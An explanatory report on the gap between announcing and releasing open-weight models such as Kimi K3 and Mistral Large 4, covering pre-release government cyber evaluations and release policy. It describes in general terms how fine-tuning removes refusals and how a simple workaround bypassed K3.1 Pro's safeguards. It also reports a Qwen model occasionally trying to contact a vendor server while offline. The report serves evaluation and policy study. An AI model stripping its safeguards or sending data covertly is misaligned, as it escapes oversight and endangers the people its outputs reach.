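# What can be done between the announcement and the release of an open-weight AI model

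## What the gap is and why it matters

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, compares these numbers to dials, billions or trillions of them, which an algorithm turns during training until the system can predict text. The final settings encode much of what the model has learned. A model is closed-weight if its developer keeps the weights on its own servers. Customers use closed-weight models, such as OpenAI's strongest GPT models and Anthropic's Claude, through an app or a programming interface (API) and never possess the files.

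"Open-weight" implies less disclosure than "open-source". People confuse the two, as the Stanford computer scientist James Landay complained to Krywko, but a developer can publish the weights without disclosing the data or the training process.

Some developers announce an open-weight model days or weeks before they make its weights available to download. The announcement may say that the model already exists or that it is coming. During the gap between announcement and release, the developer often sells hosted access, meaning use of the model through its own app or API.

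Until the model's files are public, the developer can delay or cancel the release, or change the model, and other people can try to persuade or compel it to do so. After that, nobody can recall the files. In 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI twice left a gap of less than two weeks between announcement and release, for Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### One word for two events

Developers, journalists and officials use "release" for both the start of hosted access and the publication of the weights. In *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026), the Beijing Municipal Government wrote that Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, then that the company planned to release the weights "soon". Mistral AI tagged Mistral Large 4 "MODEL RELEASED" on 6 October in its *Changelog* (2026), and noted underneath that open weights were still to come.

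This loose wording matters because someone who read in mid-July that K3 was "released" could easily conclude that it was too late to do anything about it, when the public could not yet download any of its files. On Hugging Face, the website where most developers post their weights, Moonshot AI's placeholder page, *Kimi-K3* (2026), was still counting down to the release. On 25 July the clock showed one day, 20 hours and 49 minutes left, and 230 people had signed up for an email when the files appeared.

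### Three patterns

When Moonshot AI announced K3 in *Kimi K3* (2026), it made the model available in its apps and API the same day and said the full weights would follow by 27 July. White House officials accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model, but the weights still came out on the promised day, as the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) recorded in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*.

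Moonshot did the same in the autumn with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced immediate hosted access and weights "by Nov 4". *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a report in the Panamanian newspaper Metro Libre, dates the API launch to 23 October and the release of the weights to 4 November.

Mistral Large 4 followed the same course. The company opened a public preview on 6 October and planned to publish the weights on 27 October, according to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. La Nación's *Así es Mistral Large 4* (2026), which draws on AFP and Reuters, gives the same release date. The weights came out on 29 October, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. That was two days after the date in the first two reports, but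 *Mistral Large 4*, from Austria's news.at, says the company promised the weights only by the end of the month. The difference is small, but it shows that the developer can change the release date.

OpenAI handled its 2025 open model differently. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on 31 March 2025 that the company would release an open-weight language model in the coming months. OpenAI postponed the model twice, the second time for more safety tests, and published it as gpt-oss on 5 August. The public had no hosted access to it before then. A gap like this can be long, but most outsiders have nothing to examine during it.

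Many open-weight models have no gap between announcement and release. Two secondary accounts, Digital Applied (2026) and AI Tech Connect's *Kimi K2.7-Code*, date the coding model Kimi K2.7-Code to 12 June 2026, with weights already on Hugging Face. Its developer, Moonshot, had also announced and open-sourced K2.6 on the same day in April, according to CnTechPost's *Moonshot releases and open-sources latest model Kimi K2.6* (2026). Mistral offered Large 3 on Hugging Face and through its API when it announced the model in December 2025, and published Medium 3.5 as open weights in April 2026.

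| Model | Announcement | Public access in the gap | Weight release | Gap in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI gpt-oss | 31 March 2025 | None | 5 August 2025 | 127 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 2 December 2025 | No gap | 2 December 2025 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | No gap | 20 April 2026 | 0 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 28 April 2026 | No gap | 28 April 2026 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.7-Code | 12 June 2026 | No gap | 12 June 2026 | 0 |
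| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | App and API | 27 July 2026 | 11 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 6 October 2026 | API preview | 29 October 2026 | 23 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October 2026 | App and API | 4 November 2026 | 12 |

Moonshot's dates can differ by a day between accounts. Beijing is 12 hours ahead of New York in summer and 15 ahead of San Francisco, so the same moment often falls on two calendar dates. Krywko says Moonshot unveiled K3 on 17 July, while Fortune (2026) published its report on the 16th. Time zones may not fully explain the discrepancy, since the Beijing city notice also gives the 16th. Whether the gap is 11 or 12 days hardly matters to an argument, but it would matter to anyone working to a deadline.

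This sample is incomplete, with eight cases from only three developers. Still, Moonshot and Mistral both published weights on the day of announcement as recently as spring 2026, and both began releasing them later when they moved to a larger flagship model. Moonshot went from about one trillion parameters to 2.8 trillion, and Mistral from 675 billion to one trillion.

### Why developers leave a gap

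Moonshot has given one technical reason for the K3 gap, and no others. It said it was working with "inference partners and open-source maintainers" to align details and make the rollout reliable. Inference means running a finished model to produce answers, and inference partners are the companies that will host K3.

The K3 announcement gives an example of what there was to align. When many requests begin with the same text, a server can store its work on that text and reuse it, which is called prefix caching. The usual way of doing this does not fit K3's new attention mechanism (the part of the network that relates each piece of text to the rest), so Moonshot wrote a new version for vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models, to be released with the weights. Moonshot charges $3.00 per million tokens (word fragments) of uncached input and $0.30 for cached input, so a host without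 the new code would have had trouble competing.

The preparation seems to have worked. Willison found seven providers already offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter on the day of the weight release, and The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) lists serving software that Moonshot published with the weights. That so many providers could serve a model of this size within hours suggests that some of them had private copies beforehand, though Moonshot hasn't confirmed this. If they did, the gap is a period when the public lacks the weights but companies other than the developer may have them.

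Mistral gave two other reasons for its three-week gap. It wanted developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities to test the model, and it wanted time to continue training. Mistral reported that the published model scored 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding in a command-line terminal, against 28% for the preview. The model that people downloaded on 29 October was therefore stronger than the one they had been trying since 6 October, so they could not reliably judge the released weights by testing the preview.

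None of these reasons fully explains why developers announce a model before releasing it. A developer can prepare serving software or run tests before the announcement, and Mistral published a 675-billion-parameter model on the day it announced it. The technical explanation also seems weaker for K3.1 Pro, which is K3 with further training. Much of the July software should carry over, yet the gap was a day longer. Developers must have some other reason to announce early, but they have said less about it.

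Revenue is an obvious possible motive for the gap, because the developer has no rival hosts for its own model until the weights are released. Fortune put the price of Moonshot's K3 at $15 per million output tokens, against $4.40 for the Chinese developer Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $0.87 for DeepSeek V4. It put Moonshot's annual recurring revenue at over $200 million. But the evidence is mixed. Krywko reports that Moonshot ran out of computing capacity and stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled K3, so for much of the gap it could not have served every customer who wanted to pay. When the weights came out, most of the seven other hosts charged the same prices as Moonshot, so the end of exclusivity did not start an immediate price war. And Mistral sold its preview at half price for the first two weeks, which suggests it was seeking users more than income.

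Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, explained to Krywko why a company short of chips would want to give its weights away. Other firms' data centres can then run the model for customers the developer could not serve, while the developer keeps selling its own subscriptions. On his account, releasing the weights is part of Moonshot's business plan, and a long delay would do the company some harm.

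Publicity is probably another reason for the gap. Announcing a model and releasing its weights later makes two rounds of news, and the countdown page with its waiting list kept people interested in between. Moonshot also showed K3 to crowds at the World AI Conference in Shanghai before the weights were out. No developer in the table has given publicity as a reason.

### What changes at the weight release

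While a model is available only through its developer, every request passes through servers that the developer controls or contracts for. The developer can filter what goes in and out, watch for patterns of abuse, and close an account. It can also replace the model its customers are using. In July 2026 Mistral redirected the name "mistral-ocr-latest" to a new version of its text-recognition model, and everyone who used that name got the new version automatically. In September it deprecated the old version and retired it the next day.

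Publishing the weights ends this arrangement, first by letting others make copies. K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, which takes about three and a half hours to download on a one-gigabit connection, and nobody needs permission to keep them or pass them on. By 4 August, eight days after the weight release, a third party had uploaded its own copy to Hugging Face, with Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card attached. If Moonshot had changed its mind that week, it could have deleted its own page but not the other copies.

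The safeguards go next, and they go in two ways. Filters and monitoring are separate programs that run on the developer's servers, and a person who downloads the weights simply does not run them. Refusal training is different because it sits inside the weights. Mistral reports that Large 4 turns down 96.6% of malicious cyber requests on average, across prompts from three public test sets, and its chart has Kimi K3 at 94%. Those figures describe the models as published. Fine-tuning, which is further training that changes a model's behaviour, works on the same numbers that hold the refusals. Someone who trains the model on examples of harmful requests followed by helpful answers can wear the refusals down while leaving most of its abilities alone. (Moonshot says it also took cybersecurity data out of K3.1 Pro's training, which is an attempt to limit the ability itself.)

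The developer also can no longer see how people use the model. A copy on a private machine sends no logs to Moonshot. Another hosting company can monitor the traffic to a copy it runs, if it chooses, but Moonshot, which knows the model best, learns nothing from that traffic.

Finally, nobody can force people who have downloaded the weights to update them. Suppose a researcher had found on 28 July that K3 gave unusually good help with some kind of attack. Moonshot could have corrected the model on its own service within days and published new weights. But anyone with the old weights could have kept using them, and the people who wanted help with such attacks would have been the least likely to switch.

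A licence still applies after the weights are released. K3's licence requires a company that sells access to models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot once it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over 12 months. Large 4 has a comparable condition, and news.at reports that anyone who wants to offer it as a service needs a commercial licence from Mistral. Such terms influence cloud providers, which have lawyers and something to lose, but do very little to restrain someone who runs the weights anonymously.

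Hosted access also carries risks. People persuade hosted models to answer requests they are meant to refuse, and a competitor can train a new model on the models' outputs. But a developer who notices either problem can respond with a change that applies to every user at once.

### Who can run a model the size of K3

Anyone can download K3, but very few people own a machine that could run it. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which Moonshot stores in a compact format called MXFP4. The format uses four bits for each parameter plus an eight-bit scale factor for every block of 32, or 4.25 bits per parameter. That comes to about 1.49 terabytes. The files on Hugging Face total 1.56 terabytes, presumably because some parts are stored at higher precision.

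A model's weights have to fit in the fast memory of AI chips for it to run at a useful speed. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes. Twenty H100s would just about hold K3, with almost no memory left for the text it is working on. The best gaming cards have 32 gigabytes each, so K3 would need 49 of them.

K3's mixture-of-experts design greatly reduces the computation needed to run the model, but only slightly reduces the memory. The model contains 896 small sub-networks, or experts, and uses 16 of them for each token, so only 104 billion parameters are active at a time. Since the next token may need a different 16, all 896 have to be kept in memory. Moonshot recommends linked systems of 64 or more accelerators.

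K3 needs too much hardware to run on home computers or on the machines of most small organisations. Digital Trends expected cloud providers and larger companies to be the first to offer it at scale. But a person who wants to use K3 without Moonshot's supervision can go through a host that has the 64 chips, and seven hosts were offering it on the first day. Each host decides what to filter and what to log. The licence gives Moonshot some say over large hosts, but a host with revenue under $20 million needs no separate agreement. The hosts also don't all depend on American chips. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) notes that Huawei has announced support for running K3.1 Pro on its Atlas and Ascend systems.

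Fine-tuning K3 generally takes more memory than running it, so fewer people could remove its refusals themselves. How much protection this offers is debatable, because one group with access to a cluster can do the work once and post the altered weights for everyone else to download. The barrier is also lower for other models. Mistral published a compressed version of Large 4 that runs on four of Nvidia's B200 or B300 chips, which a mid-sized company can buy or rent by the hour.

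## What outsiders can find out before the weights are public

Two government testing bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined Kimi K3 while its weights were still private. They published their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) on 23 July, seven days after Moonshot announced the model and four days before the weights came out.

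The assessment covers only hacking. It gives a fairly clear picture of how K3 performed in July, but a week of testing left many questions unanswered.

### Two tests of hacking ability

The institutes used ExploitBench to test how well K3 writes exploits, which are pieces of code that turn a software flaw into an attack. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built the benchmark from 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each vulnerability, the model receives a vulnerable build of V8 and the patch that fixes it, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on another Chinese open-weight model. Because the patch shows where the flaw is, the benchmark measures how much damage a model can do with a known flaw, not whether it can find a new one.

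The scoring uses 16 flags for successive achievements. A model earns the early ones by reaching the faulty code and making it crash. Later flags require it to read and write memory that should be off limits, then to take control of the program's flow. The highest achievement is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code they choose on the target. A model's score is the percentage of flags it captures across all the tasks.

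K3 scored 32.2%, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for the leading US models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 tasks, while the US models achieved it on an average of 20.

Shen (2026) pointed out in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the institutes did not name those US models, which makes it harder to judge how far behind K3 was. In its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI gave ExploitBench scores of 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 40.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 38.1% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. None of these is near 76.2%, so the K3 comparison must have used stronger models or a different set-up. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in one document and 24.4% in the other, so small differences between the documents mean little. K3 was far behind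 the best US models at hacking, but it appears to have been fairly close to some that anyone could already pay to use, including Opus 4.8, which was only a few points ahead.

The other test used a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with four subnets and about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and the institutes estimate that it would take a human expert around 20 hours. According to TechInformed, the attacker scouts the network, breaks in through a web application, steals credentials, moves between machines, compromises the system that builds the company's software and finally copies out data. The later steps take more work and more specialised knowledge, so a model that reaches step 17 has done less than 17/32 of the work.

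K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11, and the leading US models to step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, within its limit of 100 million tokens. It may have been the first open-weight model to do so, since the four models the institutes list as having completed it before are all closed-weight. The best two of those succeeded in six and seven attempts out of ten.

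With one success in ten attempts, K3's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 45% (95% confidence interval). But that one success proves that K3 can complete the attack, and an attacker may not need it to be reliable. If the true rate were 10%, an attacker who tried ten similar networks would have a 65% chance of at least one complete success.

Real networks would be harder to attack than the test network. The institutes gave K3 initial access, and the network's designers had left a path through it. Nobody was defending the machines, and K3 was not penalised for setting off alerts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could autonomously attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone gave it access and directed it to attack. This doesn't show that K3 can hack companies in general, but many small organisations fit that description.

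The institutes also reported that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations. This makes its capability scores somewhat more trustworthy, because a model that keeps refusing will score below its actual ability. For the US models, the institutes avoided this problem by testing versions with the system-level safeguards turned off. The public versions have them turned on, so an ordinary customer could not readily get the 76.2% performance.

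### How the institutes reached the model

The institutes have not published how they got access to K3. They say only that they ran a selective set of tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3’s hosting setup". Since the weights were still private, they most likely used K3 on servers belonging to Moonshot or one of its partners. They could also have had a private copy of the weights, but that would fit less well with their comment about hosting.

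Testing a model on its developer's servers would have been a change for both institutes. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 by downloading the weights from Hugging Face and running them on its own cloud servers, and it deliberately sent no queries to the developer's API or to other companies hosting the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, also relied on copies that the developer did not host.

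UK AISI had planned to wait for the weights. In that study, which it published after K3's announcement, it wrote that it intended to test K3 "on this same basis, once its weights are publicly released". Clark (2026) quoted the plan in *Import AI 465* on 20 July, and the joint assessment came out three days later.

The institutes have not explained the change, and it may not have been a full reversal. "This same basis" meant a set of 70 short hacking tasks plus several simulated networks, a much bigger programme than the one they ran in July. UK AISI may have kept its plan for a full test and added a quick one. Either way, the published plan was to begin testing after findings could no longer affect the release, and the institutes then showed that they could produce something useful before that point.

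### What "preliminary" left out

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 was fuller. The 21-page report covers software engineering, science and mathematics as well as hacking. CAISI also measured how easily someone could hijack the model by hiding instructions in an email or document, and how often it answered sensitive questions about biology. The K3 assessment has none of this, so nobody could have used it in July to judge whether K3 might help someone make a biological weapon.

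Even for hacking, the testing was limited. UK AISI's 70 short tasks cover skills such as reverse engineering, web attacks and cryptography, but K3 was tested on these skills only where they came up in the simulated attack.

This affects the one number that readers might take as a summary. CAISI combines a model's results using item response theory, a method from school testing. The method gives each model *i* an ability θ and each task *j* a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is

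$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all its recorded successes and failures, then puts the abilities on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. Most models' records cover several kinds of hacking, but K3's covers only ExploitBench, so the institutes gave K3 a wider margin of error.

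The wider margin accounts for the smaller number of tasks, but not for the possibility that K3 is unusually weak at this kind of task, because the formula uses a single ability score for each model across all tasks. The Decoder gives a reason to suspect such a weakness. If Moonshot trained K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude, as US officials allege, the training data would contain few advanced exploits, since Anthropic's filters block requests for them. This explanation is unproven, but if it is right, K3's exploit score understates its other hacking skills, and someone with the weights could try to add the missing training.

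UK AISI and CAISI updated their page on 12 August, more than two weeks after the weights became public. The updated page is still based on the same selective set of tests.

### How long government assessments take

Of the models below, only K3 had its assessment published before its weights. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes CAISI's 2025 assessment of three DeepSeek models. CAISI then assessed Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, and called it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release.

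| Model | Assessor | Announcement | Weight release | Findings published | Days from announcement to findings | Domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1, with the older R1 and R1-0528 | CAISI, via NIST | August 2025 for V3.1 | August 2025 for V3.1 | 30 September 2025 | About 40 for V3.1 | Hacking, software, science, maths, hijacking, jailbreaks, political bias, cost |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | CAISI | 6 November 2025 | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 | Hacking, software, science, maths, censorship |
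| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | About April 2026 | About April 2026 | 16–20 July 2026 | About 90 | Hacking |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, within its GLM-5.2 report | About April 2026 | About April 2026 | July 2026 or earlier | 90 or fewer | Hacking, software, science, maths |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | 16 June 2026 | 16 June 2026 | 16–20 July 2026 | 30–34 | Hacking |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | 16 June 2026 | 16 June 2026 | July 2026 | 22, or at least 31 | Hacking, software, science, maths, hijacking, cyber and biology safeguards |
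| Kimi K3 | UK AISI / CAISI | 16 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 7 | Hacking |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | None known | 23 October 2026 | 4 November 2026 | None known by 9 November | – | – |

Some of these dates are uncertain. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report has 8 July on its cover but cites a share value from 17 July, so CAISI either published it after the cover date or revised it. The date for DeepSeek V4 Pro is inferred from UK AISI's remark that the model came out five months after Anthropic's Opus 4.5. CAISI may also have published some of its V4 Pro scores before including them in the GLM-5.2 report.

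The times in the table are also longer than the testing itself takes, because they include the time officials need to write and approve a report. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, within 24 days of the model's release, but did not publish its findings until 12 December. It could presumably have shared the results with other officials sooner if a deadline had been pressing.

Even so, the broad assessments came out three weeks or more after the weights were released, and Moonshot's two gaps between announcement and release lasted only 11 and 12 days. An institute that starts on the day of the announcement can probably finish a narrow study in that time. For a broad study, the developer would have to delay the release or give testers access before the announcement.

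### K3.1 Pro and the missing second assessment

When Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro in October, it published its own figures for the model's hacking ability. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* noted that nobody had independently verified them. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI seems to have published an assessment before the weights came out on 4 November or in the days that followed.

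CAISI may have been unable to repeat what it did in July. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and it stopped publishing its regular assessments in August, according to HeadTopics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*. The government hired a director in April and fired them within days, and the next director resigned after a few months. UK AISI has had no comparable trouble that would explain its silence, though it may have tested the model and kept the results private.

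According to Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5*, the private testing firm Artificial Analysis found that K3.1 Pro had the strongest hacking skills of any open-weight model on the firm's benchmarks and refused none of its questions on safety grounds. Colville's account implies that this result was available when Moonshot published the weights.

Ordinary use during the gap also produced information, mostly about how useful the model was. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* that, by the day after the weight release, the ranking site Agent Arena had placed K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models based on more than 17,500 real sessions. People who use a model for their jobs will quickly discover whether it handles commands reliably, but they have little reason to find out whether it can help with a pathogen.

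### How closed models differ

There is too little public information for a neat comparison of how many days evaluators have had with closed models. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not release it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported, so outsiders can't check whether it sets a minimum testing period.

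CAISI had access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud APIs, so it didn't have their weights either. But it could test versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without the system-level safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do. The developer of an open-weight model could offer the same access between announcement and release without sharing the weights, and this would be an easy way to make a one-week test more informative.

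A deadline also matters less for a closed model, since the company can still act on a problem that an evaluator finds a month after launch.

### What hosted access can show

If a hosted model completes an attack in a test, the model can do it. A failure proves much less, because the tester may have used a poor prompt, provided the wrong tools or stopped too early. For example, GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics until CAISI used a custom prompt from the developer that specified how to lay out the answer. AISI warned that its results probably understated what open-weight models can do, since it had made no special effort to get their best performance.

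K3's 32.2% on ExploitBench is a lower bound on what it can do. The institutes tested it for a few days with their own tools and budget, and criminals with months to work may get better results.

Hosted access also lets outsiders see how the model responds by default to harmful requests, although the response depends heavily on how they ask. GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious requests that CAISI sent it, but none of the exploit-writing tasks that CAISI gave it without a stated criminal purpose. Artificial Analysis met no refusals from K3.1 Pro, probably for a similar reason. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reported that the model refused nearly all direct requests for help with an attack but that a simple workaround defeated those refusals.

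A tester who uses someone else's server can't easily tell which part of the system is responsible for an answer. The developer may have put a filter in front of the model, added hidden instructions or stored the weights at lower precision to save money. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared K3 on its developer's service, which had a filter, with the published weights on another company's servers, which had none. This is the right comparison, but it only became possible after 27 July. K3 also used step-by-step reasoning in only one of the two versions, so any difference between them could come from either the filter or the reasoning.

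With its own copy of GLM-5.2, CAISI could choose the precision and check its set-up by reproducing two of the developer's published results. It could also be sure that the model didn't change during the tests.

### What requires the weights

Testers can't learn what someone misusing a downloaded model could do with it until its filters and refusals are removed. That requires a copy of the weights or a developer willing to do it for them.

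Evaluators who have the weights may still not test a model with its refusals removed. CAISI had GLM-5.2 on its own servers but left the refusals in place for every test. It describes its safeguard results as a lower bound because it only measured how easily someone could misuse the model by prompting it.

Secrecy is another reason to want a private copy, because whoever runs the server can read the test questions. A serious test for biological weapons risk may contain information that a government would not want to send to any company, especially one in a rival country. Even harmless private questions lose their value once a developer can train on them. CAISI keeps its biology questions private. The K3 assessment did not include them, as would be expected if Moonshot or a partner was running the model, though the institutes have not given this as the reason.

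Some research also involves looking inside the network while it works, for example to see whether a model represents a request as harmful before it answers, or to search for behaviour that its developer has trained it to hide. Outsiders can't do this through an API, because it returns only text. UK AISI, which has a Model Transparency team, says some of its work needs access to weights.

Some behaviours are too rare for a week of testing to catch. In the autumn of 2026, researchers at Cohere Labs found that one of Alibaba's Qwen models, while running offline, occasionally tried to send a line of text to an Alibaba server. According to Colville, it did so in fewer than one in 100,000 tasks, and later investigators thought it was probably an accident of training. A tester would need to run about 300,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing something that happens once in 100,000. Public weights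 make such behaviours easier to find because many independent groups can run the model at once for as long as they like, as several did with Qwen, but by then it is too late to prevent the release.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI did a worst-case fine-tuning test before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that malicious parties could enhance the model's harmful capabilities, so a rigorous assessment has to include the changes they could feasibly make.

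In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. They used reinforcement learning, which has a model practise tasks and strengthens whatever led to success. For biology, the model practised tasks related to creating biological threats and could browse the web. For hacking, it practised "capture-the-flag" challenges, which are security puzzles solved by finding a hidden string of text. They then compared the altered models with closed-weight models and other open-weight models. OpenAI kept the altered versions private.

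The altered gpt-oss still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had rated below "High" in both fields on its internal scale for dangerous capabilities. The company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and agreed that the larger gpt-oss model had not reached High either, even after training with what OpenAI called its "field-leading training stack".

OpenAI also asked how much the release would add to what people could already download. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss-120b. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might increase biological capabilities slightly but would not substantially advance the frontier for open-weight models. They say these results contributed to the decision to release.

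This is much stronger evidence than a test of default behaviour. OpenAI had the weights, the computing power and some of the best people in the world at this kind of training, so in August 2025 few misusers could have gone further. But OpenAI was judging a product it wanted to publish, using its own thresholds. Training methods also improve, and anyone who downloaded gpt-oss can apply later methods to the same weights. The comparison with existing open-weight models has a different weakness, because every release raises the baseline for the next one. Successive developers could each truthfully report a small increase in dangerous capability even if the total increase was large.

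No outsider could have done this to K3 between 16 and 27 July without a copy of the weights, and there's some evidence that it would have made a difference. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro largely by training K3 further, and reports that it scored 74.7 on ExploitBench, in a table reproduced by IT之家. The institutes measured 32.2 for K3. Moonshot's test set-up may differ from theirs, Moonshot also changed part of the network's design, and few misusers could train a model on that scale. But if the two scores are even roughly comparable, further training could more than double the ability that the institutes measured in K3, whose weights came out in July.

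### What a one-week result can support

The K3 assessment was good enough to show that K3, as released, could not write exploits as well as the best American models. This was an urgent question, since some officials might reasonably have feared that Moonshot was about to publish a model that could. K3 scored 32.2% against 76.2% and achieved full code execution on none of the tasks against 20, a difference too big to blame on an awkward prompt.

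One complete attack in ten attempts could also justify warning the owners of poorly defended networks that a model with this ability will be downloadable in four days. Such a warning does little harm if it is exaggerated, so it doesn't need a precise success rate.

Comparing K3 with GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public, helps show what K3's release would add. K3 beat GLM-5.2 by about eight percentage points on ExploitBench and six steps on the simulated network. That looks like a real but moderate advance in what anyone could download. These results don't show what K3 would add in biology, or how the two models would compare after both were fine-tuned.

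Asking a developer for a short delay requires less evidence than trying to stop a release permanently, because the developer can still publish later. An alarming result or a specific untested danger may be enough to justify a delay. In July, officials could have told Moonshot that nobody outside the company had published a biology test and asked for two more weeks to run one. A permanent restriction would require a much firmer estimate of the worst case, which a week of hosted testing can't provide.

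A week's result also cannot support an official statement that a model is safe to release. That would require evidence about modified versions of the model in every field where they might do serious harm. The institutes made no such claim for K3, but others may wrongly draw it from their results. "Well behind US rivals" was an accurate headline about two hacking tests, but a busy official could easily read it as a verdict on the whole model.

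Testers can reduce this problem by deciding before an announcement which results would lead to which requests. Suppose they had agreed to request a two-week delay and a version without safeguards if a model achieved full code execution on five ExploitBench tasks. They would then have known on the morning of 23 July whether K3's result called for those requests, and would not have spent any of the remaining four days arguing about what counted as alarming.

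## What a government can require of a developer under its own law

UK AISI and CAISI could test Kimi K3 in July, but neither could make Moonshot act on the results. A government needs legal power over a developer to do that, and most such power lies with the jurisdiction where the developer is based, which is China for Moonshot, the European Union for Mistral and the United States for OpenAI.

A government can ask a developer to wait, but the developer may refuse. It can also require notice or testing, which leaves the decision to publish with the developer, or it can forbid publication. In late 2026 the US government mostly asked developers to wait. The EU required notice and testing, and had recently gained the power to restrict a model. China required a filing before a public launch, and had drafted rules that might let it block the export of weights.

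### The American review

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of the most capable models. Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026) reproduces the main clauses. Under these, the developer of a "covered frontier model" can give the federal government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are covered, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026).

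The public may wait much longer than 30 days. The law firm Fenwick points out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* (2026) that the government's 30 days come before the partners get the model, and that a public release usually follows the partner phase.

The executive order compels nobody, and it states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance, as Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) adds that this disclaimer covers the publication of models as well as their development. So the order would give officials no power to hold back an open-weight model's weights, even if the model did badly in the review.

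In 2026, neither Moonshot nor Mistral left as long as 30 days between announcing a model and releasing its weights, so a full review of a similar release would have to start before the announcement.

The question lost most of its practical importance on 4 August, when the White House presented AI companies with a finished framework that leaves out open-weight models. The framework covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, according to Ramkumar's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (2026). Chinese open-weight models are also exempt, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

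These accounts come from unnamed people, and they leave some room for the exclusion to change. CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) says open models are excluded "at least for now", and Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) says a breakthrough in capability could bring an exempt model under review later. Outsiders cannot check what would count as a breakthrough. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that the White House had no plan to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) says open-source developers were largely left out of the preview that the big companies got.

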